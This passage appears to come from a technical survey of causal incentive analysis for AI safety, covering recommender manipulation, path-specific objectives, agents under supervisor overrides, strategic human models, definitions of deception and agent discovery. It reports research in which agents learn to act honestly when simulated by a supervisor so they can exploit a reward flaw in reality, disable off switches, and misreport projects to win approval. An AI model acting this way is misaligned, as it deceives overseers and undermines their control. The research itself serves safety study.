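| They stay moderate | 0.4: show the neutral post | 0.4: show the neutral post |

The system makes the same recommendation in both rows if its predictor models unchanged users, but if the predictor is trained on click data, the system shows the polarising post only if such posts change people. The training data may also include both moderate and extreme users. If extreme users account for a share $s$ of the recorded showings of polarising posts, the predictor learns a click rate of $0.4 + 0.3s$, and the recommendation reverses once $s$ exceeds one third.

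These results are consistent with the theorem about instrumental control incentives. Once the predictor is fixed, a post's score does not depend on what happens to this user's opinion, so none of the four cases has such an incentive. Kenton and colleagues use a different standard, under which an influence is goal-directed if the system would adapt its policy to changes in how its actions exert that influence. By this standard, the recommender with the click-data predictor influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

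A more detailed ordinary diagram would not have changed the test's result. One could add a node for how easily posts sway people, with arrows to past users' clicks and to the present user's opinion, and draw arrows from past clicks through the predictor to the score. The path test would still find no incentive on the present user's opinion, because opinion and score are connected only by a common cause, not by a directed path. A directed path appears only if the system's own posts supply data for a later round of training. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a precursor to *Agent Incentives*, recognised a similar limit. It notes that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy. Armstrong and Gorman's mace example also showed this.

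Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis" and on the work that applies it, including the paper on reward tampering. If two readings of one graph lead to different conclusions, the graph alone is not enough to determine which is right. They propose trusting the analysis only when no non-decision mechanism responds to another mechanism. They think this is often a reasonable assumption, and they leave extending the analysis to dependent mechanisms for future work. The doubt mainly concerns findings of no incentive, since a path from the decision through a variable to utility still means that the graph admits an incentive.

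### Whether learned components meet the condition

The condition is a version of the principle of independent mechanisms, a standard assumption in causal modelling. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes the principle, which assumes that the process generating the data consists of separate modules, one per variable, which stay the same when the distributions of other variables change. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere.

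*Causality in the human niche* (2025) separates two claims that are often both called the independence of causal mechanisms. The interventional claim is that changing one mechanism does not change the others. The statistical claim is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. The paper also points out that similar objects share causal properties, so learning about one does give information about the rest.

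A user model trained on other people's clicks violates both claims. It can predict a new user only because people resemble one another, and training would have produced a different model if the public had reacted differently. A reward model trained on human feedback also violates both, because its designers need it to respond to how people judge answers. Almost every system with a learned objective therefore fails the condition if it is taken literally. A handwritten reward rule that later training doesn't alter can meet it much more easily.

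A designer can ask more narrowly whether the learned objective would have been different if the agent's actions had affected the protected variable differently. In a simulation, the designer can change how posts affect opinions, keep the click table fixed, retrain the predictor and check whether its predictions change. This test is harder to run with real users. Everitt and colleagues suggested training on posts offered individually, which works if opinions shift only over a series of posts. If a single post changes the user's opinion before the click, as in the running example, a predictor trained on that data would still give the polarising post 0.7.

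Research on more robust reward models mostly addresses a different kind of dependence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward models often learn to reward features such as length or style that don't make an answer better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) filters out information that is irrelevant to the true reward. This would not help the recommender, because a changed opinion does cause more clicks, so a filter that keeps the causes of clicks would keep it.

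MONA fails the condition by design. Farquhar and colleagues use the ordinary path test to rule out a control incentive on later states, but the overseer approves actions for their expected later consequences. If those actions had different consequences, a well-informed overseer would approve different ones and the agent would learn a different policy. This dependence is meant to make MONA useful over the long term, but it also let the loan-application model learn to hide nationality.

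*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) drops the restriction on mechanisms. It gives every mechanism a function that may depend on all the others, so the model allows a trained predictor to respond to its users. It also no longer represents utilities as nodes. If one agent wants more bicycles and another wants fewer, their utility nodes would be related logically rather than causally, which would violate the independence of mechanisms. The paper's aim is to establish when a group of agents acts as one, not to repair the path test.

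### Specifying which effects count

The label "predicted clicks" does not specify what the prediction holds fixed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* removes this ambiguity by defining the objective as a particular causal effect. Kenton and colleagues cite the paper as a fuller account of what the redesigned recommender was probably meant to do.

The designer first divides the state into a robust part $S$ and a delicate part $Z$. A part is delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political views are an example, because there may be no acceptable way to rank them in a reward. The price of an asset is another, because deliberately moving it may be illegal market manipulation.

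The agent then maximises

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the total utility if it takes action $a$ while the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action $\bar a$. This objective counts every effect of the action except those that pass through $Z$. The agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$ because its action makes no difference to the version of $Z$ used in the score.

The default still has to be chosen well, as the click table shows:

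| Default post | Opinion used in the score | Neutral post | Polarising post | System shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Moderate | 0.5 | 0.4 | Neutral |
| Polarising | Extreme | 0.6 | 0.7 | Polarising |

Neither version has an incentive on opinion, yet they recommend different posts. The paper's preferred approach is to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a policy that the designer trusts, and use the result as the default. If that is not possible, the designer can assume a rule for how the state changes naturally or freeze it at its current value. The redesigned recommender freezes it.

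Kenton and colleagues' condition is stricter than it needs to be, because an objective with a simulated default can violate it even when the objective works as intended. Suppose neutral posts began to make users extreme. With the neutral post as the default, the simulation would use an extreme opinion, and the system would switch to the polarising post. The objective therefore responds to how posts affect opinions, but it does not reward the system for any change of opinion that its own choice causes.

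Over several time steps, no experiment can measure the objective directly. An early robust state $S_1$ affects both later robust states and later delicate states, but only its effects on the robust states count towards the objective. The calculation therefore uses the value of $S_1$ under the agent's action for the effects that count, and its value under the default for the effects that don't. $S_1$ can't take both values in the same run, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions about independence.

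The paper tests the method in a small problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective, which scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path, goes the long way and earns 1. With a 10% chance of random actions, this agent sometimes pushes the person by accident, though it never plans to. It then takes the short way, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

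The second experiment uses Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, with users' interests as the delicate state. Path-specific objectives slowed drift in those interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the three ways of setting the default gave similar results. Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy, rotating the learners between environments, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommender more accurate. Some drift remained under every method, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see.

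The method therefore assumes *stability*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence the delicate state is unlikely to damage it by accident. The paper compares a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Stability is hard to prove, though a single example can disprove it. The paper suggests that political views may be fairly stable, since people already encounter many attempts to influence them. But if the content that interests a user most also radicalises them, removing the incentive will not protect them. According to the paper, several earlier proposals, including the redesigned recommender, implicitly rely on the same assumption.

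### One environment, four learning algorithms

So far, systems with the same graph have differed in how someone built the objective, but they can also differ in how the agent learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what they call a modified-action Markov decision process. The agent's policy proposes an action, but a separate rule determines which action takes place. This rule can represent a supervisor who steps in, a safety filter or a damaged motor, and it may depend on the agent's whole policy.

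They compare four algorithms, which differ in what they assume about the agent's next action:

- **Q-learning** values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next. It assumes that the next action will go ahead, so it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the next action that its own policy proposes, and learns the same policy as Q-learning.
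- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that actually takes place. It takes account of future overrides but not of an override of its present action.
- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they take account of every override.

In one experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, which earns −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the expected reward that follows from these payoffs:

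| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

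Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well in simulation so that it can exploit the reward function's flaw in the real task. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in simulation, but did not learn to look honest. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor, which caught them every time they reached the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may be preferable despite their low reward, because their failures reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

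Earlier researchers had guessed that the important difference was whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

The original diagram for this problem has an information link from the override rule to the policy, which could suggest that the agent observes overrides before it acts. Kenton and colleagues later replaced this link with an arrow from the mechanism of the executed action to the agent's decision rule. They draw this arrow because they assume that agents optimise perfectly. A Q-learner's final policy does not depend on the override rule, so its mechanised graph should not contain the arrow. The mechanised graph of an agent trained by evolution strategies should contain it, even though the ordinary graph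 of the environment is the same for both agents.

Ignoring overrides is not always safer. Langlois and Everitt also used two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

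A designer could get the desired behaviour in both cases by treating the two disturbances differently. If the algorithm records the agent's intended action rather than the one that took place, drunkenness becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The designer can still treat the supervisor's interventions as overrides, which Q-learning ignores. This requires the disturbance to depend only on what the policy proposes in the current state, so it does not work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy, as in the simulation experiment.

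## Modelling the human as a fixed response or as a strategic player

In most of the diagrams so far, the people around an AI system are part of its environment. The recommender's users, for example, click at fixed rates. A modeller can instead draw a person as a second player with their own goals, which may completely change the predicted behaviour even though every arrow stays in place.

A person drawn as a chance node has a fixed response rule, and the AI system optimises against it. If the modeller draws the person as a decision node and adds a utility node for them, the diagram becomes a game graph and no longer specifies the person's response. The person and the AI system each choose a policy that works well given the other's. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only their own policy.

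The path test gives the same answer whether the person is modelled as a fixed response or as a strategic player. If the system's output influences the person's response, and that response influences the system's utility, then a directed path runs through the person whichever type of node represents them, and the answer is "maybe".

### One graph, three predictions

Suppose an AI system reports on projects to a human, who approves or rejects each one. Each project is good with probability 0.3. The system knows whether the project is good, but the human sees only the report, which is either "good" or "bad". The system gains 1 if the human approves, whether or not the project is good. The human gains 1 for approving a good project, loses 1 for approving a bad one and gets 0 for rejecting.

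Suppose first that the human's response is fixed, and the human approves with probability 0.9 after a "good" report and 0.1 after a "bad" one. A system that always reports "good" gets approval with probability 0.9, while an honest system gets it with probability $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. The system therefore always reports "good", and the human loses an average of 0.36 per project.

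If the human instead chooses how to respond, and the system cannot commit to a way of reporting, the probability of approval is 0 in every equilibrium. If "good" reports led to approval more often than "bad" ones, the system would always report "good", and the report would carry no information. The human's average payoff from approving would then be $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so the human would reject everything, which contradicts the assumption. By the same argument, "bad" reports can't lead to approval more often, so both reports must lead to approval equally often. Since only 30% of projects are good, at least one report must leave the chance of a good project at 30% or less. The human rejects after that report, and therefore after both.

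Economists call messages cheap talk when they can't be verified and sending them doesn't directly affect either side's payoff. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that how much such messages can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree. Here the system wants approval regardless of quality, so the human ignores its reports. If the system were honest and the human trusted it, each would gain 0.3.

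Finally, suppose that the system can commit to a policy and the human knows what it is. Let the system report "good" for every good project and for a share $x$ of the bad ones. After a "good" report, the probability that the project is good is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x},$$

which is at least one half as long as $x \le 3/7$. At $x = 3/7$ the human is indifferent and, by assumption, approves. (A slightly smaller $x$ would make approval strictly better.) The system reports "good", and gets approval, with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$. No other policy does better. The human approves only when a project is at least as likely to be good as bad, so good projects must make up at least half of all approvals, and only 30% of projects are good.

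This is Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's model of Bayesian persuasion, published in 2011. The numbers come from their example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible.

| Model of the human | System's reports | Approval | Human's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Always "good" | 0.9 | −0.36 |
| Strategic, no commitment | Ignored | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic, knows the committed policy | "Good" for all good projects and 3/7 of bad ones | 0.6 | 0 |

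### Which model fits a trained system

Developers often freeze an AI system's policy before deployment, after which the system receives no reward. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues argue that such a system still acts as if it were optimising its training reward, so a diagram with that reward as the utility node can still predict its behaviour.

The 0.6 prediction requires that the system commits to a policy, that the human knows the policy, and that whatever process chose the policy took the human's reaction into account. Freezing the policy meets only the first requirement, by preventing the system from revising it when the human changes how they respond. Suppose developers train the system on raters who follow the fixed response rule and then freeze it. Training rewards "good" reports every time, so the system always reports "good". New users might approve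 90% of its projects at first, but they will reject everything once they notice that every report is the same. The frozen system therefore moves from the first row of the table to the second as its users learn.

Reaching the third row would require selecting policies by how well they do with users who already know them. A company might do this by releasing several versions and keeping the one whose advice people still followed a year later. This resembles the evolution strategies in Langlois and Everitt's experiments, which compare whole policies. Training that rewards each report separately, while the human's rule stays the same, would push the system past the best point, which is reporting "good" for three sevenths of the bad projects, because one more "good" report always appears to raise the reward. If the system reported "good" for half of the bad projects, a "good" report would mean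 only a 46% chance of a good project, and approval by informed users would fall from 0.6 to 0.

The strategic model's results also depend on what the human believes. A human who wrongly thinks the system is honest will approve every project it calls good. The system can then get approval every time, and the human loses 0.4 per project, which is worse than under the fixed response. If the human makes a smaller mistake, knowing the policy but thinking that 40% of projects are good, they will tolerate false reports on up to two thirds of the bad ones. The approval rate then rises to 0.77, and the human loses about 0.17 per project.

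The system's best policy can depend on how many reviewers are paying attention. Suppose a share $k$ of projects goes to inattentive reviewers, who follow the fixed response rule, and the rest goes to attentive reviewers, who know the committed policy. If the system misreports 3/7 of the bad projects, it gets approval with probability $0.6 - 0.02k$. If it always reports "good", only the inattentive reviewers approve, and the probability is $0.9k$. Always reporting "good" is better once $k$ exceeds about 0.65. Below that, the attentive reviewers also protect the inattentive ones, because the system misreports only 3/7 of the bad projects to both groups.

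Game theorists can represent some of these limits while still treating the human as strategic. Hammond and colleagues allow for players who settle for a result within some margin of the best. If the human tolerates an average loss of 0.1, the system can misreport 4/7 of the bad projects and get approval with probability 0.7. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe games in which each player has private beliefs about which causal graph is correct and about what the other players believe. The modeller then has to find out all of these beliefs, and Vonk and colleagues warn that the game may be too complex to solve in practice.

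### Choosing between the two

The best argument for a fixed response is that a designer can measure it, for example as an approval rate, whereas a strategic model needs assumptions about what people want, what they know and how well they reason. Many users will never learn an AI system's policy, and a single user's habits may hardly change over the period the diagram covers. A fixed response also gives the system a well-defined best policy, while a game may have many equilibria.

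The best argument for modelling the human as strategic is that people's measured response depends on the policy in place at the time. People who approve 90% of projects after a "good" report probably do so because such reports have been reliable. A designer who uses that 90% to predict approvals under a policy of always reporting "good" assumes that people will keep trusting the reports, but the policy would destroy that trust. The argument is strongest for people with a lot at stake and many chances to learn, such as auditors, regulators and professional investors.

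Vonk and colleagues use both approaches to model a country that sends an explicit or vague threat to deter an attack. In the first version, the adversary's attack is a chance node, so the modeller needs to know how likely an attack is in each situation. In the second, the adversary is a player, so the modeller needs the adversary's payoffs instead, and the game has eight Nash equilibria. They add that the line between chance and decision can be subtle. For example, they usually draw the country's military strength as a chance node, but that may be wrong if the country can build up its forces over the period being studied. The period matters in the same way for the human reviewer, who may follow a rule out of habit this week but be able to choose a different one over the coming year.

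Sometimes the two models have to agree. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch gave a test for this in 2003, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates. One decision *strategically relies* on another if changing the policy at the second can make a previously optimal rule at the first suboptimal. To test whether the human's decision relies on the system's, one adds a node for the system's policy with an arrow to the report, then uses d-separation to check whether that node carries information about the human's utility once the human's decision and observations are known.

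In the approval example, the system's policy carries information about the human's utility, because the meaning of a "good" report depends on that policy. If the human can also see the project's quality directly, the policy adds no further information. The human's best rule is then to approve exactly the good projects, whatever the system reports, so modelling the human as a chance node with that rule gives the same prediction as modelling them as a strategic player. A fixed response is therefore a safe simplification when the human can check the facts, but a risky one when they have to rely on the system's report.

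Safety researchers model the human in different ways. Everitt and colleagues draw the human in reward modelling as a process that generates feedback data. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns a human's goals by watching the human act, they draw the human as a decision-maker who shares the system's utility. They note that the two proposals are closely related if the human's actions are treated as feedback. In their diagram of debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and compete for a human judge's verdict. Both systems have decisions and utilities, but the judge has no utility. A fixed verdict rule leaves out the possibility that a judge who knew the debaters' policies could learn to discount their most misleading arguments.

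### Why the incentive definition does not carry over

The instrumental control incentive is defined in terms of every optimal policy, but in a game a policy is optimal only relative to what the other players do. This makes the definition hard to apply to the approval example. With the fixed response, the system has an incentive on approval, because its utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 if approval took the value it would have had after a "bad" report. In the equilibria without commitment, the system has no such incentive, because the human rejects whatever it reports. With commitment, it is unclear how to apply the definition. The best policy for the system to commit to is not optimal in the definition's sense, because if the human's rule is to approve after every "good" report, the system's optimal policy is always to report "good".

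A game can also have several equilibria, and an incentive may exist in some but not others. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent has the incentive in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. They list extending incentive definitions to games as a priority for future work and call it "by no means trivial". When they apply the existing tests to a game, they assume that every action except the last has already happened, which leaves a problem with one decision.

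One obstacle is that information can have negative value in a game. A lone agent can always ignore what it observes, so observing more never lowers its best attainable utility. In a game, however, other players may act differently because the agent knows something. Suppose an AI system sells used laptops for their owner at a fixed price of 4. Half of the laptops work. A working one is worth 6 to the owner and 10 to a buyer, and a broken one is worth nothing to either.

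- If the system can't tell which laptops work, buyers pay 4 for something worth 5 on average. The owner gets 4 instead of keeping a laptop worth 3 on average.
- If the system can tell and buyers know this, they expect it to keep the working laptops and offer only broken ones. Nobody buys, and the owner is left with an average of 3.
- If the system can tell but buyers don't know this, it keeps the working laptops and sells the broken ones, which gives the owner an average of 5.

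The same information link is therefore worth −1 or +1, depending on whether the buyers know about it. The example follows the pattern of George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market.

The reassuring half of the path test can fail as well. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, discuss a game between a leader and a follower, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

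| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Neither player sees the other's move, so the graph has no arrow between their decisions. The path test therefore rules out any incentive for the leader to influence the follower's move. This is correct as long as the follower's policy is fixed. Top is then always better for the leader, the follower answers with left, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader can publicly commit to playing bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. A commitment to choose between top and bottom with equal probability earns 3.5, and the best commitment, top two thirds of the time, earns about 3.67. (If the leader committed to bottom in secret, the follower would stay with left, and the table gives the leader only 1.)

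The leader gains by influencing the follower's *policy*. The ordinary graph has no arrow for this influence, but mechanised causal graphs can include one. In a game, a missing path therefore rules out an incentive only if the other players cannot react to the agent's policy as a whole. Farquhar and colleagues' proof about MONA is limited in the same way. The path test treats the overseer's way of giving approval as fixed, so the proof does not cover an overseer who changes their standards after studying the trained system.

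Koller and Milch's reliance test applies to games, but it shows whether one agent's policy matters to another, not whether an agent would gain by influencing a particular variable.

### Interventions before and after policies are chosen

Causal games let us ask precise questions about such systems even without a general incentive test. A causal game is a game graph whose arrows are causally correct whatever policies the players adopt. We can therefore change something in the game and calculate the result, but we must specify whether the players learn of the change before choosing their policies.

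Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. The only information a firm's hiring system has about the worker is whether they went. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In one equilibrium, everybody goes to university because the firm hires all graduates but would hire a non-graduate with a probability of at most 60%.

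Now suppose a lottery decides whether each worker goes to university, with a probability of one half. If the firm learns of the lottery before it sets its hiring rule, it knows that a degree carries no information about the worker, so it does best to hire everyone. The worker gains 4.25 on average. If the firm doesn't learn of the lottery, it keeps its old hiring rule, and the worker gains between 1.75 and 3.25, depending on how often the firm hires people without degrees.

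The same distinction determines whether it helps to make an AI system honest. Suppose a developer replaces the reporting policy in the approval example with an honest one:

| Model of the human before the change | Human's gain if not told | Human's gain if told |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Strategic, no commitment | 0 | 0.30 |
| Strategic, knows the committed policy | 0.30 | 0.30 |

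In the middle row, the human has learned to ignore the reports, so honesty does no good until the human finds out that the reports are honest. The fixed-response model cannot represent this, because it gives the same result whether or not the human finds out. A developer who used it would see no benefit in publishing evidence that the system is honest.

Mishra and colleagues extend the method to changes that only some players can see. They prove that the changes can always be ordered so that each player chooses a policy when the game is exactly as that player sees it. In one example, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and normally both defect and serve two years each. The designer changes the rules so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only one of them. If that prisoner now cooperates half the time, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5,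 even though the designer has only added a reward. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designer also intervenes before agents choose their policies, but on a single learning agent, giving it an extra reward for a desired outcome and leaving the others to adapt.

### Defining deception

Even an honest report influences a person's decision, so influence is not always objectionable. Researchers have therefore used causal games to define deception more narrowly. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), an earlier paper by Francis Rhys Ward and other colleagues, says roughly that one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the deceiver does not believe. The paper defines belief by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true,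 and would act differently after observing that it was false.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a notion of intention much like the one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In its example, a defender is usually strong but occasionally weak. An attacker sees only whether the defender stands firm or retreats, and attacks if the defender retreats. The defender's best policy is always to stand firm, to look strong. If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak. The defender therefore intends to prevent the attack by standing firm.

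The definition gives different results for the three versions of the approval example. With a known, committed policy, the human approves a bad project that the system has called good, just as they would if they had seen that it was good. The system knows that the project is bad, and it would do just as well by reporting honestly if approval were guaranteed. By the behavioural test, this is deception, and it happens with 30% of all projects. Yet the human knows that a project reported as good has an even chance of being good. Someone who takes belief to mean confidence in a claim, rather than willingness to act on it, could reasonably deny that the system has deceived anyone.

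Without commitment, the system may call every bad project good and still deceive nobody, because the human rejects them all. It may give the same reports to a human with a fixed response. A designer who tests a system only on sceptical users could therefore find no deception in a policy that would deceive more trusting users.

With a fixed response, the definition can't be applied without more information. The behavioural test depends on what the human would do after seeing the project's quality directly, and the response rule covers only the two reports. In a strategic model, that behaviour follows from the human's utility, which makes it best to approve good projects and reject bad ones. A modeller who draws the human as a chance node can still ask whether the system gains by influencing approval, but has to specify what the human wants, or would do if better informed, before asking whether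 that influence is deceptive.

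## Testing which parts of a system are agents

After deciding how to draw the people around an AI system, a modeller still has to decide which parts of the system are agents. Many systems contain several components that learn towards different targets, and treating the wrong one as the decision-maker can hide an incentive.

### Three drawings of one system

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised an objection of this sort about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues report the objection and try to answer it in *Discovering Agents*. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates how much reward each available action will bring, and the actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimate.

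In a version with one time step, $Q$ is the critic's list of estimates, $A$ is the action, $S$ is the resulting state and $R$ is the reward. $Y$ is the critic's estimate for the action that the actor takes. The actor's utility is $Y$, because it only follows the critic's advice. The critic's utility is $W = -(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when the estimate matches the reward. The arrows are

$$A \to S \to R \to W, \qquad A \to Y, \qquad Q \to Y \to W.$$

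The critic's estimates shape the actor's policy, but the actor does not observe them before each action, so there is no arrow from $Q$ to $A$.

Drawing the actor as a chance node and the critic as the only agent gives a plainly wrong result, though it seems reasonable because the actor just follows the critic's output. In that diagram, the only directed path from $Q$ to $W$ runs through $Y$, so the path test rules out any incentive to influence the state or the reward. But developers use such systems to get reward by influencing the state.

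Adding an arrow from $Q$ to $A$ would produce a "maybe", but for the wrong reason. Suppose one action always earns 5 and another earns 0 or 16 with equal probability. With accurate estimates of 5 and 8, the actor takes the gamble, and the critic's average squared error is 64. A critic that accounted for how its estimates affect the actor's choice could reduce this error by estimating the gamble at 0. The actor would then take the safe 5, and the critic's error would be 0. The diagram would therefore predict a system that makes its reward predictable, whereas the real system is meant to make its reward large.

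| Drawing | Decisions | Utilities | Incentive on state and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic only | $Q$ | $W$ | Ruled out |
| Two agents | $A$ and $Q$ | $Y$ and $W$ | Single-agent test does not apply |
| One merged agent | $A$ | $R$ | Admitted |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two-agent diagram correct, but it doesn't settle what incentives the system has, because there is no suitable incentive concept for the influence that the actor and critic exert jointly. The merged diagram leaves out the critic and its estimates, but its path $A \to S \to R$ restores the expected incentive.

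### A causal test

Kenton and colleagues propose an experiment to choose between such drawings without assuming the answer. They define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew that its customers reacted differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

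The mouse on the icy floor shows what adapting involves. The first row below is the original set-up. Changing either the chance of slipping or the likely location of the cheese reverses the better choice, and changing both restores it:

| Chance of slipping | Chance that cheese is on the right | Expected utility of right | Expected utility of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
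| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If a mouse that has had time to learn goes right in the first and last rows and left in the other two, it is adapting to the consequences of its choice.

The full procedure turns such experiments into a diagram:

1. Vary one variable or mechanism while holding everything else fixed, apart from the one under observation. If that one responds, draw an arrow to it.
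2. Take an arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to the mechanism of $V$. Make everything directly downstream of $W$ ignore it. If $V$'s mechanism still responds to $W$'s, then $W$ matters for its own sake and not just as a means.
3. Now make everything directly downstream of $V$ ignore $V$. If $V$'s mechanism stops responding, it was adapting because of what $V$ could bring about.
4. If the arrow passes both checks, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by such arrows belong to the same agent, and all remaining variables are chance nodes.

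In the mouse example, step 1 finds that the mouse's policy responds to both the slip probability and the location of the cheese. For step 2, the experimenter could feed the mouse half the time wherever it ends up. The slip probability would then make no difference to the mouse, so its position mattered only as a means to getting the cheese. Getting the cheese has no downstream effects to cut, so it passes this step. For step 3, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, and the mouse stops adapting to the location of the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision, the position a chance node and the cheese a utility.

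The procedure finds two agents in the actor-critic system. The critic's policy responds when the effect of actions on the state changes. The actor's policy does not respond to that change if the experimenter holds the critic's policy fixed, but it does respond to changes in the critic's policy. The actor is therefore an agent whose utility is the critic's estimate, and the mistake was to draw it as a chance node.

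### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true game graph under five assumptions:

- Directed paths from each agent's decisions to its own utilities join them into a single group, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism.
- An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never switches without a reason.
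- Only the mechanisms of decisions respond to other mechanisms in the way that steps 2 and 3 detect.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way at all.

The second assumption is strong for real learning algorithms. For example, the Q-learners in Langlois and Everitt's experiments did not adapt to a supervisor who overrode their actions, although adapting would have earned them more reward. The last assumption is realistic in a simulation, but no company can make its users' opinions respond to posts in whatever way an experiment requires.

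The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. The mouse diagram has three variables and three mechanisms. If each had only two settings, step 1 would need 480 comparisons, because there are 30 ordered pairs to test and 16 ways to fix the other four for each pair. The recommender's five variables and five mechanisms would need 23,040. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient procedures exist, and also suggest running the test as a thought experiment, which takes little effort but depends on the modeller's judgement of how the system would respond.

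The procedure fails in two reported cases because the first assumption does not hold. In the first, a human and a robot take turns acting and share one utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Only the human knows the human's preferences, and the robot has to infer them. The procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Merging the actor and critic was harmless, but merging the human and robot hides the gap in knowledge that the design is meant to close. One possible fix uses sufficient recall. A single agent that knew the preferences on the human's turns but not on the robot's would have to be forgetful, which suggests that there are two agents.

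In the other case, an agent's utility is not downstream of its own decision. Suppose a regulator decides whether to inspect a factory while the owner, who cannot see that decision, chooses whether to pollute. The owner's utility depends on both choices, and the regulator's depends only on pollution. An inspection cannot change what the owner has already done, so there is no path from the inspection decision to the regulator's utility. The procedure therefore labels that decision and the regulator's utility as chance nodes and fails to identify the regulator as an agent. Yet the regulator would benefit from a known policy of frequent inspection, which would deter pollution, just as the leader gained from a public commitment in Mishra and colleagues' game. The procedure can't detect this benefit because it holds the owner's policy fixed while it tests the regulator's.

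### The answer still depends on the variables

The experiments take the list of variables as given. If the modeller omits a utility, the procedure labels its parents as utilities. If the modeller omits a decision, the procedure labels its children as decisions. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct:

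| Variables included | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Blueprint omitted | – | Decision | Utility |
| Correct reading omitted | Decision | Utility | – |

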